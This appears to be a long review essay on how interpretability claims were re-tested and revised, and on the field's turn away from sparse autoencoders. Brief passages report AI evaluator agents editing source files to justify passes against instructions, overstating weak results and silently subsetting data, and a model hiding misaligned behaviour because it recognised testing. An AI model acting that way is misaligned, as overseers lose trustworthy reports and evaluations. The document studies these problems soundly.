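| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The CCS loss, which is as low for "contains the letter k" as for truth |
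| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measurement is about something else | Probe accuracy as evidence that a model uses a property |

More data reduces estimation error, and comparisons with null models reveal much of the mismatch. Neither resolves non-identifiability, because the candidate explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

The paper distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that the observations are too weak to distinguish between explanations. It mainly affects probes, attribution methods and SAEs, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination means that the network contains several sufficient causes, such as A and B in the OR network or the backup heads behind self-repair. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is a richer set of interventions. That remedy has limits,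 since both XOR algorithms passed every interchange intervention.

### Restricting the maps

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to forbid complicated maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats whether a network implements an algorithm as always relative to a permitted class of maps, and gives reasons for choosing linear ones. Later parts of a network can easily use information in linear form, and according to the paper, there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable nonlinearly.

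The theorem needs unrestricted maps, so it no longer applies if researchers allow only linear ones. But every finding then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. If that assumption is wrong for some variable, the researcher will miss the variable, and a linear search can't reveal the mistake.

The restriction doesn't make explanations unique either. In the second XOR network, all 12 fits assigned each step to a single neuron, which is about as simple as a map can be. Linear searches can also find effects that the network doesn't normally produce, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a DAS direction in a layer of random weights. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features, such as making the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Its strictest maps, pure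 rotations, failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, but looser maps made these false pathways more likely.

The equivalent step for attribution is to restrict the model. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, but that is little help in explaining a neural network.

### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. When they tested their maps on names absent from training, IIA was low, so requiring success on new names would have shown that these maps relied on memorisation. This requirement is a good practical defence, but a map that had learned the general rule about name order could meet it even if the network contributed nothing, so the random-weight control is still necessary.

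Generalisation can't decide between the XOR explanations because XOR has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and every perfect circuit already handles them. An explanation can also generalise even if it misidentifies what a component does. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal weakened the model's answers to questions about capitals by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which apparently had nothing to do with any particular capital.

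Requiring an explanation to generalise can also lead researchers to reject a correct one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. In some pairs, neither circuit worked for the other variant, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. Each circuit may then be correct for the variant it was found on.

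### Accepting several explanations

Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that treat different quantities as basic but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability could likewise accept several explanations of a network if they help people predict or control it. None of the theorems contradicts this position, because researchers who hold it no longer claim to have found *the* circuit.

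Asking a precise question works best for attribution, where it often makes the score unnecessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it is sensitive to small changes in ten features. The check never reports sensitivity that isn't there, and it detects real sensitivity over 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the check won't work for a whole image.

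Circuit explanations can be equally good for one purpose and not for another. Both {A} and {B} predict the OR network's output perfectly, but an engineer who removed A to switch the behaviour off would find the output unchanged, because B still works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits, rather than an arbitrary one. That is easy for the OR network, but the list for the first XOR network would have more than 45,000 entries, so a usable report would have to describe what they have in common.

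## Which features of a claim went with later revision

Even careful authors could not have avoided some of these revisions. Comparing the revised claims with those that have largely survived re-testing might show what made a claim likely to fail.

### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this to the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and a few attention heads that pass them the start year. They measured

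probability difference = probability of endings above the start year − probability of the other endings

GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on the first measure. A model that always answered "99" would score 100% without reading the start year, so the paper added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. The "99" model would almost always score 0% on this, and GPT-2 scored 6%.

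To test the circuit, they fed the rest of the model a sentence whose start year ended in 01. The probability difference was still 72.7%, or 89% of the original, and the second measure rose to 8%. When they instead gave only the circuit the 01 sentence, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. Other circuits of similar size did very badly unless they shared a complete path with this one.

Hanna and colleagues also reported the limits of their account. The circuit recovered 98.8% and 88.9% of performance on two new kinds of prompt, but only 67.8% on a list of rising years until they added another MLP and two heads. When a sentence gave the end year and asked for the start year, GPT-2 used the same circuit and wrongly chose later years. The researchers found that the model's activations arranged the start years in order, which seemed to explain how it compares them. But removing the dimensions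 that held this arrangement barely changed performance, so they didn't claim that the model relies on it.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examined the task with a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of tool Anthropic used in its rhyme study. Many features promoted large years, broadly matching the original result, but the features as a whole were less uniform than that result suggested. One strongly promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another contributed only when the start year was 11, and others promoted even numbers or multiples of five.

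This is only weak evidence against the original account. Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, with the start year 1711, and acknowledged that combining several prompts might have removed some irrelevant features. Hanna and colleagues had already reported that no single neuron computes greater-than, and that the MLPs might work as a lookup table. A feature for the year 11 fits that possibility well. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used another method to find a circuit that does the task, while 100 random circuits of the same size failed at it on average. The circuit claim still stands, but how the MLPs make the comparison remains an open question, as it was in the original paper.

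### Curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to spend a week on ten neurons in the image network InceptionV1 and spent months. They split the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

- The neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to appear with curves.
- They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
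- They have no important second function.
- Together they cover every orientation.

The team tested these claims in several ways. Images optimised to activate the neurons always came out as curves, but researchers later drew wrong conclusions from such images about "dog" neurons in the same network, so the team's other evidence matters. They drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. They also drew angles to check whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the neurons, and the response grew as they rounded the angles into curves.

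The evidence that the neurons had no second function was weaker. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons responded to them. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's total activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and showed that many of the images labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves, but one person did all the labelling. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), largely the same team put their account of how the network detects curves to a test that very few interpretability claims have faced. They used the account to build curve neurons by hand, and these responded much like the natural ones.

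In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the network. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that none of the neurons covered, and the 2020 paper had pointed out these gaps in its plots. That paper had also described neurons that respond to curves in two directions. An SAE split one of these neurons mainly into two single-curve latents and one double-curve latent, and the double-curve latent weakened as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty. The re-test upheld the finding that the neurons detect curves but narrowed the claim that they cover every orientation, though Gorton presents it as an early report based on examples.

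The re-test nearly used the wrong network. A popular PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 had a slightly different normalisation step, which changed its behaviour significantly. If Gorton had not noticed, a software error could have looked like evidence against the original finding.

### Circuits during training

Most circuit studies examine one fully trained model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for four tasks, including greater-than and indirect object identification (IOI), throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

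The IOI analysis checked whether the three main steps of the algorithm stayed the same in the models that learned the task. At each step, it compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with that of ablating every head that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for over 70% at the last step. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

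Individual heads did not keep their roles throughout training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took over. The algorithm also varied a little. Pythia's counterparts of GPT-2's negative name movers contributed to the right answer, and the 160M model had no duplicate token heads. The study therefore supports a claim about the algorithm's steps and the types of head involved, but a claim naming particular heads would have become false during the same training run. All Pythia models learned from the same data, so agreement between sizes is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated families would be. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues also did not verify that their circuits were complete, because the available test required too much computation.

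### The claims side by side

In the table, "baseline" means the original paper tested its interpretation against a simpler method, a null model or a rival explanation. "Models" is the number of models in the main analysis, and "coverage" means the paper measured how much of the behaviour or the model its account explains. Six of the claims developed over many papers and have no single original to score, so some of their cells contain a dash.

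| Claim | Setting | Baseline | Models | Evidence | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation maps show what a network learned | Real | – | – | Visual | – | Overturned |
| Class-selective neurons matter most | Real | – | – | Correlational | – | Overturned |
| A model uses whatever a probe can read | Real | – | – | Correlational | – | Overturned |
| SAE latents make better probes | Real | – | – | Correlational | – | Overturned |
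| CCS finds truth through logical consistency | Real | Yes | 5 | Correlational | No | Overturned |
| Othello-GPT's board is nonlinear | Toy | Yes | 1 | Correlational | No | Overturned |
| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | Real | No | 1 | Interventional | No | Overturned |
| Automatic finders miss known circuits | Toy | Yes | A few | Interventional | Yes | Overturned |
| Attention weights explain predictions | Real | – | – | Correlational | – | Narrowed |
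| Steering vectors control traits | Real | – | – | Interventional | – | Narrowed |
| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | Real | No | Many | Mixed | No | Narrowed |
| 26 heads carry out IOI in GPT-2 | Real | Yes | 1 | Interventional | Yes | Narrowed |
| Networks add with the clock algorithm | Toy | No | 1 | Interventional | Yes | Narrowed |
| Group networks multiply matrices | Toy | No | 1 | Interventional | Yes | Narrowed |
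| Group networks use cosets instead | Toy | Yes | 228 | Interventional | Yes | Narrowed |
| A single direction controls refusal | Real | No | 13 | Interventional | No | Narrowed |
| Language models plan rhymes | Real | Yes | 1 | Interventional | No | Narrowed |
| SAEs are poor at steering | Real | Yes | 1 family | Interventional | No | Narrowed |
| SAEs reveal little of what a model learned | Real | Yes | 1 family | Correlational | No | Narrowed |
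| Single neurons are mostly unreadable | Real | Yes | 2 | Correlational | Yes | Narrowed |
| Othello-GPT has a board and uses it | Toy | Yes | 1 | Interventional | No | Upheld |
| A circuit in GPT-2 computes greater-than | Real | Yes | 1 | Interventional | Yes | Upheld |
| Neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves | Real | Yes | 1 | On inputs only | Yes | Upheld |
| The IOI steps persist across training and size | Real | No | 1 family | Interventional | Yes | Upheld |

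Three of the four upheld claims were included for comparison with the revised ones, so the table can't show how often claims hold up. The last row relies mostly on the original study's own checks. Many cells are judgement calls made after the outcome was known.

### Judging the predictors

Later work revised five of the six claims about toy models and 15 of the 18 about real models, which is the same rate. But the toy claims faced stricter tests. Other researchers could copy the group networks exactly, retrain them many times and attempt proofs about them. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are not public. If errors in claims about small networks are easier to find, the equal rates could mean that a smaller share of those claims were wrong in the first place.

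Claims with a baseline were revised almost as often as claims without one. Among the 18 claims with a scorable original, later work revised nine of the 12 with a baseline and five of the six without. The CCS paper already included the near-tie with principal component analysis that critics later cited against it. The Othello team used an untrained network as a baseline, but that comparison could not show that they had chosen the wrong labels for the discs. The revised claims usually lacked a baseline that tested for their particular mistake, and it is much easier to identify the right baseline afterwards.

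Claims based on one model were revised slightly less often than the others (six of nine, against eight of nine), but this is not a good reason to study fewer models. The greater-than and curve-detector claims were each about a named network, so results from a second network can't refute them. Other researchers narrowed the clock and rhyme findings by testing networks of a different design or size. So testing one model is risky mainly when the claim, or the way readers repeat it, is about models in general.

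Proxy metrics are harder to count, because nearly every score in interpretability is a proxy for something. In some of the clearest failures, the proxy could be good even though the claim was false, as with the CCS loss and the automated interpretability scores for SAEs. Hanna and colleagues noticed the equivalent problem with their own score and added a second measure to address it. It is therefore useful to ask whether anyone has looked for an easy way to score well on a proxy without the claim being true.

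Claims whose coverage had been measured tended to be revised less severely. Later work overturned one and narrowed five of the nine claims with a coverage measurement, and overturned three and narrowed five of the nine without one. Even claims with high measured coverage were sometimes revised, as happened with the clock and the IOI circuit. Reporting the prompts on which an account fails, as the greater-than paper did, probably leaves less for others to correct.

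The largest difference was between types of evidence. Later work overturned five of the eight correlational claims but only two of the 13 interventional ones. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06 before any correction for having looked at several columns, so the difference doesn't meet the dead salmon study's standard for a discovery. It does have a plausible explanation, which is that correlational claims in interpretability were often worded as claims about what a model uses, and correlation alone can't show that. Causal tracing shows that interventional evidence isn't enough either if the claim concerns a different intervention from the one tested. The curve detector claims rested on changes to the input, which was the right kind of evidence for claims about what the neurons respond to.

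Pessimistic claims were no less likely to be revised than optimistic ones. Four of the 24 claims were critical of a method or of single neurons, and later work revised all four.

### Which claims get re-tested

Researchers don't choose what to re-test at random. They have re-tested GPT-2's IOI circuit many times because it is famous and the model is small. Nobody has counted the claims that have never been re-tested.

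Selective re-testing can make one kind of claim look less reliable than another when both are equally reliable. Suppose there are 100 correlational claims and 100 interventional ones, and 20 in each group are wrong. Correlational claims are quick to check, so researchers follow up their suspicions and re-test 15 of the wrong ones and 10 of the sound ones. Interventional claims take longer to check, and researchers re-test 5 wrong ones and 20 sound ones, mostly to build on them. In the published record, 60% of the re-tested correlational claims would then have failed, compared with 20% of the interventional ones.

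The features also occur together. For example, all the toy claims about arithmetic and groups measured coverage, and the claims with no single original paper were mostly correlational. Twenty-four rows are too few to separate these effects.

### Rerunning many results at once

Re-running a whole batch of results is one way around the problem of fame. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that checked 30 interpretability projects in early 2026. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the results.

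These figures overstate the problem. AI agents produced 20 of the projects, and only ten came from published human research. A check counted as failed if any of three runs failed it, and one of the checks was for redundant code, on which the evaluator and human experts agreed only 30–40% of the time. The human projects passed 78.9% of all checks, slightly more than the agents' 75–76%. Some defects were real, though they don't by themselves make a project's claims false. One human project lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

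A claim can be wrong even when the code behind it runs. An agent that studied IOI found a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it slightly favored the wrong name, yet the agent wrote that the result strongly supported its hypothesis. Re-running the acronym study gave a different correlation because the agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, comes closer to testing the claims themselves. An AI agent worked out what each component does in six published circuits, and the researchers compared its descriptions with the experts'. Some of the disagreements revealed problems in the experts' descriptions. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so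 the label is partly right but incomplete. In a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box, several heads did not consistently behave as the experts had described.

The experts' groupings held up better than some of their labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's predictions little. The researchers used this to score each grouping from −1 to 1, where a positive score means heads are more interchangeable within their group than with the nearest other group. In the five circuits they tested, expert groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18.

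The researchers mixed shuffled data into the agent's experimental results to test how much it relied on its memory of the IOI circuit. Accuracy dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the agent used the evidence, but memory may have helped it stay accurate when less was shuffled.

In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues had three AI systems try to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, giving the systems only the claim to be tested from each paper. Human experts scored the best system between 83% and 92% on four aspects of its work, from experimental design to analysis. These scores measure how well the system ran the experiments, not the share of claims that held. A run that contradicts the original paper can still score well if the system explains the difference plausibly.

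The reproductions also show how a re-test can go wrong. Testing one claim required a particular steering method, but a rival system substituted a more familiar one. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas the best system tuned the strength on separate data. A negative result from the rival would have been weak evidence against the original claim.

### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would start with a random sample of published claims, including obscure ones. Coders who don't know the claims' later history would record the features in the table. Other researchers would then run the same tests on every claim: a null model, the best simple baseline, an intervention, new inputs and a second model. A third group would judge the outcomes without seeing the coded features.

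A study testing whether a feature of a claim goes with later revision would need nearly 100 claims with the feature and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between revision rates of 40% and 60%. Joshi and colleagues' collection of 186 claims is about the right size, but the claims come from only 50 papers, and claims from the same paper are likely to hold up or be revised together.

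The work required is considerable but not unreasonable. In the MechEvalAgent study, human experts needed an average of 3.35 hours to check each human-written project, so 200 projects would take one person about four months of full-time work. That estimate covers only checking and re-running existing work, and the new experiments would take far longer. MechEvalAgent needed about an hour per project, but it tended to pass doubtful cases, and in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass despite instructions not to. A study that relied on such agents should therefore include some claims its organisers know to be false, such as "features" from an untrained network, and report how many of them the agents accept.

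## How quickly researchers changed their minds

A re-test changes a field only when researchers act on it, which can take much longer than the re-test itself. After a mistaken claim is published, it takes time for someone to publish serious criticism, then for the original authors or the leading groups to accept it, and then for people to work differently. The first delay is fairly easy to date, but dating the other two often depends on testimony, because researchers rarely announce that they have changed their minds.

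### From claim to criticism

The table shows how many months passed between the first public version of a claim and the first version of an early, serious criticism of it. For SAEs, the criticism is a paper by Farrell and colleagues, who got poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model.

| Claim | First version | Criticism | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation shows what a network learned | December 2014 | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 | 46 |
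| Randomisation tests expose bad saliency maps | October 2018 | Yona and Greenfeld, October 2021 | 36 |
| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | February 2022 | Hase and colleagues, January 2023 | 11 |
| CCS finds truth through logical consistency | December 2022 | Roger, March 2023 | 3 |
| Networks add with the clock algorithm | January 2023 | Zhong and colleagues, June 2023 | 5 |
| SAEs find features that researchers can use | October 2023 | Farrell and colleagues, October 2024 | 12 |
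| Patching one direction can create an illusion | November 2023 | Wu, Geiger and colleagues, January 2024 | 2 |
| SAEs are poor at steering | January 2025 | Arad and colleagues, May 2025 | 4 |

The median delay between a claim and its first criticism is 8 months, and every claim in the table made since 2022 drew criticism within about a year. These delays look short partly because the table includes only claims that have already been criticised. A claim from 2023 that draws its first criticism in 2027 can't be in the table yet, whereas a claim from 2014 has had time to show a long delay.

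A stronger criticism often follows the first. Farquhar and colleagues published their proof about the CCS loss a year after the original paper and nine months after Roger's post. Jørgensen and Hansen's fuller reply to *AxBench* came 16 months after that paper.

### From criticism to acceptance

Some researchers quickly accepted at least part of a criticism. In the comments under Roger's post, Burns accepted the case for random probes but defended the rest of the CCS result. Heap and colleagues took a year to narrow their conclusion about SAEs and random transformers, and Cammarata took six years to reject the car-and-dog circuit.

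The team that tested SAE probes changed its mind in three months. Its members had wanted SAEs to succeed, and they describe in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how discouraging it was to see promising results disappear.

These authors all publicly stated their revised views. When an author quietly stops defending a claim, there is no date to record, so the typical delay is unknown and may well be longer.

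### The enthusiasm for SAEs

The best-documented change of opinion concerns SAEs. After Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, other groups took up the method. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Some researchers had doubts from the start. One participant in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* considered the first results good news but still thought the field was far from useful, because its explanations accounted for so little of what models do.

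In May 2024, Anthropic reported millions of features in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, dates the height of enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the week of that release. He says that for the next ten months people talked about interpretability as though it consisted of SAEs, and that junior researchers he met were baffled to hear of other approaches. On 5 August 2024 he wrote on Twitter that this convergence looked premature, because SAEs had no record of empirical success that would justify neglecting the alternatives.

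There was little evidence either way at that point. As late as February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that there were few negative results about SAEs on practical tasks, and that each promising result it cited came from a single example, with baselines of varying quality.

### Google DeepMind changes course

On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that the Google DeepMind team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. The immediate trigger was the experiment in which ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did. Smith and colleagues called that result disheartening but said they wouldn't have changed direction because of it alone. They also cited the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering that other papers had reported in the previous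 five months.

The lack of successes troubled the team more than any single failure. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods. The clearest successes involved rather contrived cases, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text). The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still considered future work on them valuable and planned to keep them as one of its tools.

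This team accepted the findings and changed its practice at the same time. Its announcement appeared two months after *AxBench* and five months after the unlearning paper. In it, the team named the topics it would explore instead, including models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

### Two reactions from outside the team

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a very different view in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He bet that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He said that Anthropic was "doubling down" and aimed to detect most model problems by 2027, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He presents SAEs as the breakthrough that made features readable, but he bases his optimism mainly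 on newer work that traces how features influence one another.

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott drew the opposite lesson in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a model whose weights fill terabytes can't be compressed into an explanation a person could grasp without losing the rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. They listed five disappointments, including pictures of what neurons respond to, saliency maps, and SAEs. They described the returns on interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and recommended spending less on it.

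Their list is fair about most of the methods, but they go too far in saying that none of the field's findings has held up. The findings on curve detectors and on Othello-GPT's use of a board both survived re-testing. They recommend representation engineering instead, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns across many neurons. It often relies on steering, which has its own reliability problems.

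Their article also has two versions that describe the March announcement differently. According to the newsletter version, Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly limits this to SAEs.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts defended the field against people who dismissed it, but conceded that it had not yet done much for safety. His example was GPT-4o's extreme flattery earlier that year. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without analysing the model's circuits or features.

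### The pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. On 1 December the team made this its official position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

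In the post, the team says it made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research. For much of 2024, it had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, and the team felt it had learned little about this in the first six months. It learned much more from practical tasks such as probing and unlearning. The team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

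Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They computed the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind says it would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

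Later that month, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) adopted the new label, listing pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Four days after the Google DeepMind post, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI and had led its work on SAEs for GPT-4, though he was speaking only for himself. He gave two reasons for pursuing the goal. Full understanding could distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. It is also more likely to carry over to future systems that differ from today's, because someone who knows why a safety method works can tell when it is about to stop working.

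He also disputes the idea that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. Every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he compares the IOI circuit with his own team's recent circuits. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. His team's circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly harder test, in which researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over all kinds of training text instead of over one type of sentence.

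The comparison favors the newer work because Gao's team trained new models designed to have few connections, whereas Wang and colleagues had to explain GPT-2, an existing model. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models.

One commenter replied that a person can't hold all the detail in a large model, an objection close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's, and that self-repair makes even approximate answers hard to trust. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. Google DeepMind had also called full reverse-engineering one bet among several. The two sides differ mainly about how many people should work on it, and neither defends SAEs as the route to complete understanding.

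### Whether it took insiders

Potts has argued that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until influential insiders began to say the same, and that opinion then turned too far against SAEs. He is not neutral, since he helped develop both *AxBench* and a rival family of methods, but parts of his account can be checked.

The author lists support him. Smith and colleagues cited three negative results besides their own, and members of the team had worked on two of them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, whose lead authors did the work in Nanda's mentoring programme, and Arthur Conmy co-authored the unlearning paper. The third result, *AxBench*, came from outside the team. Nanda also co-authored the critical paper by Leask and colleagues on SAEs of different sizes. In December 2025 the team thanked several people, including Potts, for making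 its new arguments before it did.

The timing supports him less. In August 2024 the field had hardly any negative results to ignore. Potts was pointing to missing evidence, which is easier to overlook than a failed experiment. Once *AxBench* supplied an experiment, the leading team cited it within two months.

It can also be reasonable to give an insider's negative result more weight. Suppose a rival group would report that SAEs fail 90% of the time if they do fail, and 45% of the time if they work. A group that has invested in SAEs might report failure 60% of the time if they fail, but only 10% of the time if they work. Someone who began undecided should be 67% sure that SAEs fail after the rival's report, and 86% sure after the insider's. This doesn't justify the rush into SAEs in 2024, when there was little evidence to weigh.

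### Whether the field overreacted

Researchers do not appear to have abandoned SAEs after March 2025, since the number of papers per year kept rising. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and related areas. One dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to the middle of October.

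Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. They selected the studies themselves and dated each by its latest version, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. Work on some of the later papers must also have begun before the announcement. Even so, the figures make a collapse unlikely. Two papers from November 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), show that the work continues.

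The mix of topics may have changed, though the numbers are small. Studies mainly about designing better SAEs fell from 12 of 53 in 2025 to 10 of 66 in 2026, while studies of speech and images rose from 1 to 11. Smith and colleagues had advised researchers to put less effort into improving reconstruction scores, and the fall in SAE design studies fits that advice.

The large companies didn't give up on the idea either. Anthropic moved to transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Google DeepMind, which had said it would keep SAEs in its toolkit, announced Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of such tools, on 22 December 2025.

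Researchers' opinions may still have changed too much, even though their practice didn't. Potts reports that the announcements made people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole, and one version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article made the same generalisation from SAEs to the whole field. There is very little other evidence. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers' views before and after March 2025, or to have studied how citations of a criticised interpretability method changed. Raw citation counts wouldn't settle the question, because critics cite a method too.

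Publication counts are also unreliable. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large index of research papers, returned only 24 papers, while broader searches brought in work on mechanisms unrelated to AI. The dates and authorship of the SAE papers are therefore well established, but the mood of the field is known mostly from the accounts of a few prominent people.

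### Saliency maps in medicine

People who use interpretability methods without studying them may have been the slowest to change their minds. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 305 explained a model after training it, most often with a picture (163 studies). Only 193 of the 371 reported any check on their explanations. The review classes 104 of those checks as the judgement of experts or users and 10 as quantitative, though some of the 74 that mixed several approaches may also have included measurements.

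An expert's confirmation that a heat map highlights the tumour shows only that the map looks plausible. Guided Backpropagation could pass this kind of check even with a randomised network, but most of these studies don't seem to reflect that 2018 finding.

However, researchers were not necessarily using methods that had failed. GradCAM, which responded to randomisation as it should, is the most used method in both dental imaging and oral cancer classification. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counts 76 uses of an explanation method, 36 of them GradCAM. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found GradCAM in 31 of 127 studies. Attention maps came second in both reviews, with 9 uses in the first and 5 studies in the second, years after the dispute over whether attention explains a prediction.

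## Validation habits adopted and validation habits only proposed

Researchers who develop interpretability methods seem to have changed their validation habits more than those who apply the methods to medical images. Several checks that once exposed a mistake now appear in papers by researchers who didn't help invent them, while others appear mainly in the papers that recommend them.

### Shared benchmarks

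Developers of new sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used to report mainly how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. That score can improve while the latents become less useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

One of the measures tests for feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "starts with S" and another for "snake". Because every "snake" starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by leaving the first off whenever the second is on. The "starts with S" latent then works on most S-words but fails on a few for no apparent reason. This doesn't worsen reconstruction, so the old score can't detect it. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own, did best on five of the eight measures at typical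 sparsity, but a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them because they reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs.

SAEBench has many users. Chanin calls it the de facto standard, and the study of frozen SAEs used it. Its maintainers later added the larger probing test, which grew out of the negative results on SAE probes.

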